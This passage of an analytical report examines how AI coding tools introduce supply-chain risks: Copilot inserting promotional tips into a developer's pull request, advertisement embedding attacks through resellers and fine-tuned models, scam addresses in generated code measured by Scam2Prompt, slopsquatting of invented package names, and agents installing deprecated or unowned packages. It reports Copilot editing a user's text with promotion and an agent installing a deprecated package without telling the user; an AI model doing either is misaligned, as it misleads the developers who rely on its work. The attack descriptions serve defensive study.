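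An agent could easily have helped the code spread, though. If it had built a website that afternoon and installed the newest version of chalk, it would have brought in the payload, just as a person would have. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the security writer Kevin Beaumont joked at the time about executives who ask an AI tool for an online shop and get 389 libraries with it. His number is not a measurement, but each added library means another maintainer account that somebody could phish.

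### GitHub Copilot's "tips"

Promotional text can also come from the company that runs the agent. In March 2026, a colleague of software developer Zach Manson asked GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, to fix a typo in one of Manson's pull requests. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Is Now Injecting Ads Into Pull Requests On GitHub*, which quotes a report by the technology site Neowin, Copilot fixed the typo but also edited the pull request's description to recommend starting Copilot tasks from Raycast, another company's productivity app. TechSpot reports that the note included a lightning-bolt emoji and a link to install the app.

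A pull request's description appears under the name of the person who opened it, so readers of this one could reasonably have thought that Manson was recommending Raycast to his colleagues.

A search of GitHub found the same Raycast sentence in more than 11,000 pull requests. Neowin also reported that more than 1.5 million pull requests contained tips of some kind. A number of that size comes from searching for a marker that Copilot put next to its tips, which readers of the page couldn't see but GitHub's search could find. In *Copilot edited an ad into my PR*, a Hacker News discussion posted by pavo-etc, one participant reported that this search returned 1.5 million results.

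The marker accompanied every kind of tip, including ones about connecting Copilot to Slack, Teams or the project-tracking tool Jira, so 1.5 million is a rough count of all pull requests containing tips. The Raycast sentence accounts for less than 1% of that total. The count also includes pull requests that Copilot opened itself, where the same participant traced tips back to May 2025, when GitHub released the coding agent. The number of people whose own descriptions Copilot changed could therefore be much smaller.

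Manson published a screenshot on 30 March, according to heise online's *Advertisement or tip?*. Windows Central (2026) reports that Martin Woodward, GitHub's vice president of developer relations, confirmed the same day that Copilot had been adding "product tips" to pull requests and that GitHub had disabled the feature after feedback. In a statement to Windows Central the next day, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, also avoided calling the tips advertisements.

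Many developers called Copilot's tips advertisements. GitHub said that a logic error had caused tips intended for Copilot's own pull requests to appear in ones written by people, according to Particle.news' *GitHub Disables Copilot 'Tips' in Pull Requests After Outcry*. Raycast said that it had no advertising arrangement with GitHub, and a Raycast employee wrote on Hacker News that the company had not known about the tips. Tim Rogers of GitHub called the tips a "wrong judgement call", according to heise online.

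Both explanations, a logic error and a wrong judgement, can be true. The error would explain why the tips spread to Manson's pull request, but Copilot had already been adding them to its own pull requests for ten months, which looks like a deliberate product decision.

The developers' description of the sentence as an advertisement also seems fair. Raycast's denial is good evidence that Raycast did not pay for it, but the sentence also promoted Copilot, and a company can advertise its own product without being paid. A tip about Copilot might be welcome in Copilot's settings, but it is hard to distinguish from an advertisement when it appears in someone else's pull request with a link to install another company's app.

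It was not adware in Wang and colleagues' sense, because there is no evidence that GitHub had a fraudulent purpose. The text also appeared only in the description of a proposed change, not in the executable code of Manson's product, so people who used his software would not have seen a banner or been redirected.

The episode shows that a vendor can place promotional text in work that carries a developer's name, across a very large number of projects. The identical wording and the hidden marker suggest that the software around Copilot's language model, not the model itself, inserted the recommendation as a ready-made block. If so, training the model to refuse advertising requests would not have prevented it, because nobody had asked the model for an advertisement.

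### Advertisements in a model's answers

An outsider can also try to make the model itself advertise. Guo, Tang and Huang (2025), in *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents*, call this an advertisement embedding attack and describe two ways of doing it. (This is a different Guo from the lead author of RedCode.)

One route is through a reseller, a company that offers cheap access to several commercial models through a single service. Every question passes through the reseller's server on its way to the model, so a dishonest reseller, or someone who has broken into an honest one, can add hidden instructions and a list of promotional answers to each question. The model then replies accordingly. The user sees only the reply, and may well blame the company that made the model.

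The researchers demonstrated this on Google's Gemini 2.5. They gave the model a list of false, hateful or promotional answers and asked it questions that the list covered. Gemini recommended a gambling website when asked for the best investment advice, and a sponsor's pills when asked about losing weight. The paper shows six such answers, only two of which are advertisements, and gives no success rate over repeated trials.

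The demonstration was also easy, because the hidden instructions told the model to use the listed answer whenever a question matched. A real advertiser would also want the model to mention the gambling site in response to questions nobody had predicted. The instructions included this too, but the six published answers don't test it.

The other way is to alter the model itself. Anyone can download an openly available model, train it further on chosen answers, and upload the result for others to use. Guo, Tang and Huang trained LLaMA 3, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 this way, and report that the altered models reproduced almost 100% of the chosen answers. The training took one hour on a single consumer graphics card, an RTX 4070.

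Almost any fraudster could afford that, but the result mainly shows that the models had memorised what the researchers taught them. The training data for this test included falsified history and hate speech, so the test is only indirect evidence about advertising. The researchers say they first noticed the attack in underground markets, where people were distributing altered models to bring visitors to gambling sites. They cite a 2023 article about hiding a model that spreads fake news, which is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

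Neither experiment involved code, so the nearly 100% figure does not show how often a coding agent would put a banner in a program or choose one vendor's product over another's. Advertisers may find influencing the choice of product more tempting than a banner. An agent adding payments to an online shop must choose some company's payment service, and a model trained to prefer one company could choose it every time. The developer would see a working shop and no advertisement, and might pay that company's fees for years.

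Guo, Tang and Huang also tried defending the model with a high-priority instruction to ignore requests to insert product recommendations or distorted facts. They report that this works against hidden instructions from a reseller, but they give no success rate. They also report that it does not work if someone has altered the model's parameters.

This defence doesn't protect the model's replies. The researchers point out that a reseller can edit those as well as the user's questions. If a developer connects a coding agent to a model through a reseller, the reseller could add a redirect or change a payment address in clean code the model has written. No instruction to the model can prevent that, because the change happens after the model replies.

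## Why do models write scam links into code when nobody asks for them?

A theft in 2024 drew attention to the scam addresses that models sometimes write into code for honest users.

### The 2024 wallet theft

In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT for a Python script to buy a particular token. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) recounts the conversation from the record the trader made public. ChatGPT first wrote a script for the Ethereum network. When the trader explained that the token was on the Solana network instead, ChatGPT wrote a general script that used a legitimate Solana library but left the trader to fill in the trading platform. Neither script contained anything malicious.

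The user then specified that the script had to buy from pump.fun, a popular platform for trading Solana tokens. Programs usually interact with a platform through its API (application programming interface), which accepts requests such as buy orders. Pump.fun had no official trading API, so outside companies offered their own, and fraudsters posed as such companies. ChatGPT wrote code that sent the order, along with the private key to the user's wallet, to a fraudulent API.

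Anyone who holds a wallet's private key can spend everything in it. A legitimate service never needs the key, because the user's own computer signs each transaction and sends only the signature. Legitimate providers existed for pump.fun, but Chen and colleagues note that using them typically took more programming than a single request. The fraudulent API was convenient partly because it skipped signing on the user's computer, which keeps the key private.

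The script didn't work at first, so the user went back to ChatGPT several times to fix errors. He then ran the final version, and within 30 minutes the thief had emptied the wallet of about $2,500. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, it was his main wallet, and he blamed the mistake on being in a hurry. He could have noticed the problem each time he debugged the script, but he was looking for errors that stopped it from running, and sending the key didn't stop it.

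The dates cast doubt on Chen and colleagues' account of the theft, in which a model reproduced malicious content from its training data. Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist, said the fraudulent domain had been registered only two months before the theft, according to CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*. Chen and colleagues list October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data. If ChatGPT was running GPT-4o or a model of similar age, it could not have learned the address in training.

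An editor's note in the CryptoSlate article offers a better explanation. A screenshot of the conversation shows a "sources" section, which suggests ChatGPT found the address through its new web search. If so, the harmful code came from an outsider's web page during the conversation, and cleaning the training data would not have prevented the theft.

### How scam pages get into training data

The people behind the fake API spread its documentation across GitHub, Medium, Stack Exchange and Postman (a platform for sharing APIs), where both search engines and training crawlers could find it. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes blog tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories that promoted the API, some from fake accounts with detailed biographies and believable coding histories. Netcraft, which sells scam detection and takedown services,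 thinks the fraudsters designed these accounts for AI training pipelines. That may be true, but the accounts would also help fool human programmers.

Model developers collect text and code from billions of web pages and check little of it by hand. In training, a model learns which text tends to follow which. If most of the pages that explain how to buy a pump.fun token with a single request give the same fraudulent address, the model is likely to write that address when someone asks for such a script. Chen and colleagues found that the wording of the fake documentation closely matched the victim's request. Pump.fun did not offer the service, so there was no official page for the model to learn from instead.

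A search engine can drop a bad link in a day, but a model keeps what it learned from a page, even after the page is taken down, until its developer retrains or alters the model. Netcraft also found at least five victims who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tools. A later crawl for training data could pick up these copies, which appear under the names of honest developers.

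A model can also produce a scam address it has never seen. Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 study by the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked two models for web addresses belonging to well-known brands. In February 2026 both the study's prompts and the models' replies concerned a national postal service, and the replies included a domain that nobody had registered. A fraudster registered it 51 days later and used it to distribute a malicious Android app. The models could not have remembered a site that did not exist. They presumably put together a plausible name from the brand and some common words, and the fraudster arrived at the same name. (Invented package names create a similar opening for attackers.)

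### Auditing models with known scams

Chen and colleagues built Scam2Prompt to measure how often models write scam addresses in reply to ordinary-looking coding requests. They gave the models no web search in the main tests, so any address had to come from the request or the model.

The researchers started with two lists of known scam addresses, one kept by MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, and one by PhishFort, an anti-phishing company. The lists had about 307,000 entries in total, but only 28,570 still led to usable pages. For each page, the researchers' software extracted the visible text and passed it to a language model, which wrote coding requests based on it. Three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout) wrote about 265,000 requests in all.

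The same three models and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote code for every request. The software pulled the web addresses out of the code and checked them with three detectors: ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup. A program counted as malicious if any detector flagged any address in it.

All twelve pairings of request writer and code writer produced malicious programs. The rate ranged from 3.19%, when Llama 4 Scout wrote the requests and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the code, to 5.94%, when GPT-4o-mini wrote the requests and GPT-4o wrote the code. The average of the twelve rates is 4.24%. The rate across all 1.06 million programs is 4.15%, because the pairings produced different numbers of programs. When the researchers made the output of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini more random, malicious programs still appeared at rates between 4.19% and 5.09%.

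The rate varied more with the request writer than with the code writer. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 3.54% to 5.94% across request writers, while the four code writers were never more than 1.3 percentage points apart on the same set of requests. Other requests, such as those from real developers, could therefore give a very different rate.

"Malicious" is also a broad category here, since a script that reads public text from a scam site counts the same as one that sends the site a private key. Many of the addresses that were new to the researchers' lists no longer worked when the researchers rechecked them, so code that called them would have failed. While 4.24% of programs contained a flagged address, the share that would have stolen from someone must be smaller.

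The detectors also make mistakes. They may flag a legitimate site that has recovered from a hijacking, or miss a scam that is only a few days old. Chen and colleagues believe that using three established detectors kept such errors low. But a flag from any one detector was enough to count an address as a scam, which catches more scams but also includes every detector's false alarms. The detectors are also not fully independent of the lists the study started from. In the paper's worked example, ChainPatrol's verdict on some addresses came from MetaMask's list.

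### The stress test on 2025 models

The researchers next built a harder test, Innoc2Scam-bench, from the 3,150 requests that had led all four models to write a flagged address. Of these, 1,991 mentioned a known scam address or domain. The researchers kept a random 400 of those and all 1,159 of the others, then removed 182 that three reviewers did not consider ordinary coding requests. This left 1,377 requests, 342 of which name a scam address or domain. About half of the 1,377 concern cryptocurrency and related services. The rest include jobs for online shops, scripts that collect data from websites, and code that connects to an API.

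*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of malicious-code tests, gives slightly different figures for the benchmark, with 1,559 requests and rates of 12.7% to 43.8%. The review seems to describe an earlier version, since 1,559 was the number of requests before the 182 removals.

In the final version, seven models released in 2025 wrote flagged addresses for 12.9% to 47.3% of requests. In the table, "filtered" means the model's content filter stopped the answer. A few more answers were incomplete for other reasons, such as containing no code.

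| Model | Filtered | Completed | Flagged | Flagged, % of all 1,377 | Flagged, % of completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 553 | 799 | 178 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 1,227 | 303 | 22.0 | 24.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 115 | 1,248 | 472 | 34.3 | 37.8 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 18 | 1,355 | 597 | 43.4 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 1,351 | 612 | 44.4 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 3 | 1,367 | 628 | 45.6 | 45.9 |
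| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12 | 1,358 | 651 | 47.3 | 47.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate among completed answers was 22.3% (178 of 799), close to GPT-5's 24.7%. Counting all 1,377 requests lowers Gemini's rate to 12.9%, which makes it look much safer than GPT-5. Its filter blocked 40% of the requests, including 380 of the 1,035 that did not name a scam site.

The filter protects people, because a user who gets no code cannot run a scam link. But someone who receives code from Gemini 2.5 Pro has little more reason to trust the addresses in it than someone using GPT-5. The two models completed different requests, so their completed answers are not perfectly comparable. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared the 637 requests that all seven models completed. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote flagged addresses for 22.3% of them and GPT-5 for 25.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude Sonnet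 4 wrote them for 41.4%, and the other four models for between 45% and 49%.

The 2024 models failed on 100% of these requests because the researchers selected requests on which those models had already failed, so the lower rates for the 2025 models don't show that they are far safer. When the researchers gave the same requests to GPT-4o again in November 2025, about two months after the main tests, it wrote flagged addresses only 50.04% of the time. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model in between. Some of the fall could also come from the selection, since the original failures may have been partly due to chance. DeepSeek V3.1's rate of 47.3% is only slightly lower than GPT-4o's repeat result.

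Nobody appears to have published results on this benchmark for models released in 2026. The two models in Unit 42's study also date from 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic reported refusal rates for their 2026 models, but those tests measure whether a model turns down a harmful request. The requests in this benchmark look harmless, so a model could refuse every openly malicious task and still write a scam address.

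### How often would this happen in everyday use?

Chen and colleagues warn that the stress-test rates are not estimates of how often this happens to developers in general. The benchmark comes from about 1.2% of the original requests, chosen because four models had all failed on them.

The 4.24% average is not an everyday rate either, although it comes from the full set. The request writers started each request from a scam page, and they had instructions to use several of the page's keywords and make the request likely to lead a language model to that page. Real developers sometimes write requests like that by accident, as the victim of the wallet theft did, but most of their work has nothing to do with any scam.

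The requests that name a scam site raise a separate doubt, because a model that uses an address from the request is doing what the user asked. Excluding the 342 such requests from the stress test raises the rates only slightly, to between 13.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 48.8% for DeepSeek V3.1. Requests of this kind may affect the 4.24% figure more, since 63% of the requests on which all four models failed named a scam address or domain.

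It also weakens one of the paper's arguments about training data. Chen and colleagues found 2,029 malicious domains that appeared in the output of all four 2024 models, and they take this as evidence that different companies had collected the same scam pages from the web. But if a request names a domain, all four models may repeat it without having seen it in training.

Models can also guess a link. The paper's worked example asks for a script that uses the API of a Bitcoin-mixing service, which obscures where coins came from. The service's name is also a web address, and several models added the usual "api" prefix to it. The code from Grok Code Fast 1 included a comment that the address was an assumption and needed checking against the service's documentation.

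The best evidence that learned knowledge plays some part comes from three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. On requests that named a scam site, all three wrote flagged addresses about 46% of the time. On the other requests, the smallest did so 31% of the time and the two larger ones about 40%. This fits the idea that a model needs learned knowledge to supply an address itself, but not to repeat one from the request. However, the smallest model also wrote shorter programs with fewer addresses, so the pattern does not prove that it had memorised fewer scams.

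Studies that start from legitimate brands find far fewer malicious addresses. Unit 42 gave its two models about 685,000 prompts about 913 brands, and threat-intelligence systems flagged 0.61% of the 2.1 million unique addresses they returned. In the more random runs of Scam2Prompt, about 12% to 14% of the addresses were malicious. The models, detectors and counting methods differ, but a gap of about twentyfold suggests the starting pages have a large effect. Even the 0.61% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary coding requests produce malicious addresses, because Unit 42 wrote its prompts to exploit known weaknesses in the models and didn't specifically ask for code.

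Netcraft used plainer questions, asking a model from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. The answers contained 97 domains. Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, 5 belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive. None was an active scam site, though someone could later register the unregistered ones and use them for scams. The sample is small and doesn't involve code, but it supports the view that wrong addresses are much more common than fraudulent ones.

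For a typical coding job, the chance of a scam address is therefore probably well below 4%, though nobody has measured it. The body mass index calculator, for example, needs no outside service. The risk is probably greatest for someone who wants a specialised service with no official API, especially in cryptocurrency, where scams are common and payments are irreversible.

### Guardrails and web search

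Companies often put a guardrail around a model, a separate filter that reads requests and answers and blocks unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues tested three guardrails on the stress-test requests and the malicious code those requests produced.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, running Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, flagged none of the requests and only eight of the malicious outputs, even though the researchers had added a category for scam addresses to its policy. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452 outputs. Llama Guard 3 flagged the most, 291 (8.43%).

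These results are unsurprising, because this kind of guardrail classifies text by its apparent meaning, and a script that sends an order to a fraudulent exchange looks much like one that sends it to a real exchange. The scripts differ in who runs the address, which the guardrail cannot determine from the code.

Web search can supply some of that missing information. The researchers gave GPT-4o a search tool and told it to check whether the addresses in its code were safe, and to return a warning instead of the code if they were not. Its rate of malicious programs fell from 50.04% (689 programs) to 29.41% (405). The researchers added the search tool and the instruction together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

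In many of the remaining failures, the search found nothing about the address and the model used it anyway. In others, the results did not clearly identify the scam, or the model did not act on evidence it had found. Search can also introduce scam links, as it probably did in the 2024 theft. A model that searches for an API and then searches again to check whether it is safe may find the fraudster's tutorials both times.

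### Checking every address after generation

Chen and colleagues argue that coding products should check every address in the finished code with scam detectors before the user receives the code. Browser extensions already use MetaMask's and PhishFort's lists to warn people about dangerous sites. When the researchers wrote the paper, they knew of no production model that checked its code this way.

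The main advantage is that the check doesn't depend on the model's judgement or on how the address got into the code. A scam address the model memorised, an address it guessed, one it took from a search result and one changed by a dishonest reseller would all go through the same detectors, as long as the check runs after the last point where anyone can alter the code.

The experiments cannot show how well this would work in practice, because the same detectors decided which programs counted as malicious. Running them again would, by definition, catch practically all of those programs. It is not known how many scam addresses the detectors missed.

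Detectors are weak against new sites because they rely heavily on earlier reports, and a newly registered domain has none. Unit 42 found that fraudsters put malicious content on such domains within hours of registering them, and warns that some sites show harmless pages to automated scanners. The fake Solana API's domain was only about two months old at the time of the theft. By August 2025, Chen and colleagues found that the operation had moved to a nearly identical domain, which a list containing only the old one would have missed.

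Lists can also miss older scams. The audit found 62 domains that MetaMask confirmed and added to its list only after the researchers reported them. Chen and colleagues infer that these sites had probably been active for more than a year, because the models' training data ended by August 2024. That is plausible for sites the models had memorised, but a model may also have made up a name that a fraudster registered later.

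Unit 42 proposes collecting the unregistered domains that models tend to invent, then watching for someone to register them. It reports that this gave 18 to 51 days' warning in real cases. The watch list already contains about 250,000 domains from just two models, but it covers only names that somebody has thought to ask a model about. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells this kind of protection.

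A product could also treat an unknown address as unverified instead of safe, and ask the user to confirm who runs it. That would interrupt some legitimate work with new services, but it could catch scams that nobody has reported yet. In the wallet theft, checking what the code sent would have worked without any information about the address, because no honest trading service needs a customer's private key.

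## How do agents bring malicious packages into a project?

Models invent package names as well as web addresses. An invented package name is easier to catch, because searching the registry shows whether a package of that name exists, but this check stops working once somebody registers the name.

Suppose the owner of the body mass index calculator wants a chart of past results, and the model writes code that requires an invented package, made-up-package (a placeholder). An attacker may already have registered that name after asking the same model similar questions and noting which package names were missing from the registry. If so, the install command brings in the attacker's package, and its code runs.

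*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining "slopsquatting" for this in April 2025. He combined "AI slop" with "typosquatting", an older trick in which an attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular package's name.

According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. Churilov, an independent researcher, spent about $1,160 on model fees to collect invented package names from five models, and an attacker would pay roughly the same for a similar list.

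An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if a model invents it more than once. Mittelstand Cafe's *Paket-Halluzination* describes a test from a 2025 study by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues. They gave four models the same Python requests ten times, and 43% of the invented names appeared every time.

### How often do models invent package names?

Spracklen's study, *We have a package for you!*, is the usual baseline for how often models invent packages. According to Churilov, it covered 576,000 code samples from 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

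In April 2026, Churilov put the same 39,969 questions to five newer models and got 199,840 answers. About half the questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. The table shows his results as of November 2026, with the rates from earlier versions of his paper in the last column.

| Model | Invented, % of package mentions | Answers with an invented name, % | Refused or no usable code, % | Earlier versions, % of mentions |
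|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 1.27 | 4.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 18.77 | 5.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 8.11 | 5.80 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 1.97 | 5.89 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 31.51 | 6.10 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per package mentioned but the lowest per answer, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so it might do better in normal use.

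DeepSeek V3.2 is the only open model of the five, and its rate is close to those of Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini. The large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 therefore seems to have closed among the leading models. The test did not include smaller open models, which many people run on their own machines.

All five models invented package names more often in Python than in JavaScript, whereas Spracklen and colleagues had found the opposite. Churilov suggests that Python's naming habits are harder to learn. A Python package often has one name for installing and another for importing. For example, programmers install the image library Pillow but import it as PIL.

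Those double names also caused most of the errors in Churilov's earlier versions. He had counted some import names as invented packages although the code was correct. He had also compared the models' output with old lists of packages, so newer packages looked invented.

In the new version, he checked each name against the live registries, using two methods per registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer, because a name still counts as invented if its package was created after the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions he removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 referred to packages that already existed, and 44 were names that no registry would accept.

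The corrected rates are more trustworthy, but they are harder to compare with the 2024 rates. Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are level with the best commercial models of 2024, but he corrected only the 2026 figures. He took his package lists and general approach to extracting names from the older study, so its rates may contain similar errors. If they do, the true 2024 rates were lower than 5.2% and 3.59%, and the newer models may be no better or even slightly worse.

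The rate depends at least as much on the questions as on the model. Across all five models, it was 2.3% to 3.1% of mentions on the Stack Overflow questions and 4.8% to 5.4% on the model-written questions. Churilov treats the Stack Overflow rates as a lower bound for real use, but it isn't clear why, since questions that people actually asked are probably closer to real use than model-written ones.

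Hillah and colleagues found a much lower rate. They gave six models 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a public set of programming exercises, and report that modern code-specialised models almost never invented an import after accounting for double names. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The more likely explanation is that the BigCodeBench tasks call for well-known packages, and models invent names mostly when a request is obscure. Hillah and colleagues call slopsquatting a "tail-risk problem", which seems to fit the calculator too. If the owner asks for a simple chart, the agent should choose a well-known charting package, but the risk grows if the owner wants something that no good package provides.

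### How many invented names become traps?

The five models Churilov tested invented 2,282 different package names. All five invented 104 of them (88 for PyPI and 16 for npm). He does not publish these 104 names, which make up less than 5% of the total but account for 2,699 of roughly 6,360 mentions of invented names, or about 42%. An attacker who registered a few of them could reach users of four AI companies. This concentration also helps defenders, because blocking a hundred names is easy.

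The registries already block some of these names. PyPI's security team reviewed Churilov's earlier, longer list and reported that PyPI's rules left 41 of the Python names open to registration. Socket, a company that looks for malicious packages, judged that an outsider could register 12 of the 18 npm names. Churilov has not repeated these checks for the corrected list of 104 names, so it is uncertain how many of those an attacker could register.

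Churilov found that within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%. One package carried malware, and npm removed it. Another was empty, and a third was registered by someone who said they were reserving the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, which may be malicious, harmless, or registered by researchers to keep the names from attackers.

As a rough estimate, if the models used all 2,282 names equally often, about one package mention in 2,000 would point to one of the 25 registered names, and about one in 50,000 to the name known to have carried malware. The real risk could be higher, because an attacker would prefer the names that models invent most often. Still, most invented names lead only to an error message.

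Churilov was also able to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers, because he accidentally uploaded his list to a public repository on 30 April 2026, a day after sending it privately to PyPI and Socket. The list remained public until November. He then compared the names on it with similar names that four of the five models had invented but that he had never published. In this comparison, two of the 101 unpublished names had been registered, but none of the 87 published ones had.

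Publication therefore had no detectable effect, but with so few names, the experiment could reliably detect only a large rise, from about 1% to more than 10%. One public archive containing the list had 20 downloads, so few attackers may have seen it. Attackers also didn't need the list, because they can query the models themselves.

At least 23 other names that the models suggested belonged to packages that had hosted malware before the test began. Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting, since the models keep suggesting them after the registry has removed the malware. The 13 names on npm are less of a concern because npm has put its own harmless placeholder under each one, and Socket had classed one such placeholder on the earlier list as not exploitable. The ten PyPI packages are gone, and Churilov does not establish whether an outsider could register their names again.

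The 23 names show that attackers have held names that models recommend, but the attackers may not have chosen them for that reason. Some of the names may have been ordinary misspellings aimed at people.

A single well-chosen name can attract many downloads. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, the programmer Simon Willison describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing, and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of those downloads probably came from machines that download everything. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes a package that Claude published during a security test, under a name that a document cited but nobody owned. Fifteen real systems downloaded it, including a security company's scanner.

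### What changes when an agent installs the package?

Churilov tested models that only wrote text and excluded agents that can look things up. An agent with tools can run the install command and, if it fails, search the registry and try another package. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* argues that advanced coding agents can use these abilities to catch invented package names before they enter the code.

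Checking whether a package exists should help a great deal while a made-up name is unregistered. Once an attacker registers the name, the check has the opposite effect, because the registry confirms that the package exists and the installation succeeds. An agent that treats a successful installation as proof that it chose the right package will carry on, and a person who might have questioned the unfamiliar name may never see it.

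Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested a simple way to check package names and retry. They gave 300 Python requests to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their program searched PyPI for each package in the model's answer and used a classifier to judge whether the packages that existed looked suspicious. If the program flagged a name, the model tried again with more random output, and if that failed too, a larger Llama model took over.

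Retrying fixed only a minority of the failures. The small model gave a clean answer to 186 of the 300 requests on its first attempt, and its second attempt fixed 28 of the remaining 114. The larger model then fixed 14 of the 85 it received. The small model rarely ran out of attempts on everyday jobs such as data engineering, but it ran out up to 73% of the time on requests designed to make it invent something. More than a third of the requests were adversarial, so the overall failure rate is a poor guide to normal work.

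It seems doubtful that half of the flagged names (90 of 179) were already on PyPI as squats or poor imitations of known projects, as Raj and Sahu claim. PIL, the correct import name for Pillow, accounts for 36 of the 90 flags, and the correct import names of five other well-known packages account for another 18. Their program translated import names into package names only if PyPI had nothing under the import name, so it could flag correct code, which is the error Churilov had to correct. This may also explain some of the failed retries, since the model had no error to fix.

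Their point still holds, because a lookup cannot show whether an existing package is safe. Hillah and colleagues found the same limit with 100 requests about obscure or invented libraries. They read each package's public record and found two real packages with the sparse, recent records that a squatter's package might have. A lookup that only checked whether the packages existed would have passed both. The researchers stress that both may be legitimate young projects.

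Agents also choose package versions, and they can go wrong by picking one that is too new. Projects usually keep a lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency so that each installation fetches the same code. Nesbitt (2026) warns in *Package security problems for AI agents* that agents routinely regenerate this file. An agent asked to fix a broken build may discard the recorded versions and fetch the newest ones, including a release that an attacker tampered with that morning. In the chalk and debug attack, an agent that rebuilt a project's lockfile that afternoon might have installed the malicious versions, which the old lockfile would have kept out. Nesbitt explains how this can happen but does not measure how often it does.

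Agents also make the opposite mistake of installing obsolete software that appeared in the model's training data. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that Glow Labs, a security research group, looked for this in transcripts of real coding sessions. An MCP server is an add-on that connects an agent to another service, such as GitHub or a web browser. When asked to set up a connection to GitHub, one agent passed over GitHub's own current server and chose an older one that Anthropic had published as an example and later abandoned.

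In 98% of the sessions that Glow Labs studied, the agent seems to have supplied the old name from its training data, and in the other 2% the user asked for it. The pattern appeared with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Glow Labs found four serious vulnerabilities in the abandoned servers, which the maintainers do not plan to fix. The worst lets an attacker who can insert text into a web page run any command on the user's machine, even though the user approved only web browsing. Nobody has reported an attack that uses it.

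Glow Labs examined only sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an obsolete server, so the 98% figure describes where the bad names came from and does not measure how often agents choose them. npm has recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of these packages since July 2025, but the count includes downloads by people and automated systems as well as agents. The packages are vulnerable rather than malicious. The study shows that agents with tools install software with serious known flaws, but it does not establish whether they do so more often than human programmers.

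In one session, an agent looked up a package on npm before installing it and received a notice that the package was deprecated, meaning that its maintainers advised against using it. The agent installed it anyway and did not tell the user. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that giving an agent the right information is not enough if nothing forces the agent to act on it.

### Wrong names in vendors' own documentation

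An agent can also install the wrong package by following official instructions that contain a mistake. Many companies now publish a file called llms.txt on their websites, which describes a product for AI agents and often includes installation commands. If one of these commands names a package that nobody has registered, an attacker can register it.

Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, drew attention to research on this problem by an Israeli start-up, which Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies as Pandex. Pandex scanned 6,214 websites of defence contractors, large technology companies and members of the Fortune 500, a list of the biggest American companies. It found 8,265 such files. On 120 of the sites, or about 2%, one of these files pointed to packages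 or web domains that nobody owned.

Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) reports 227 faulty install commands. Tom's Hardware reports a similar count, 237 references in 8,565 files. Some of the package names had never existed, while others were misspelt or belonged to projects that had since moved.

The researchers registered a handful of the unclaimed names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted their server when they ran. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted the server, and a few dozen others followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, and these included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

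This is much stronger evidence than a count of invented names, because the packages ran inside real companies. It doesn't show what share of the installations came from agents, or how many agents read the same instructions without installing anything.

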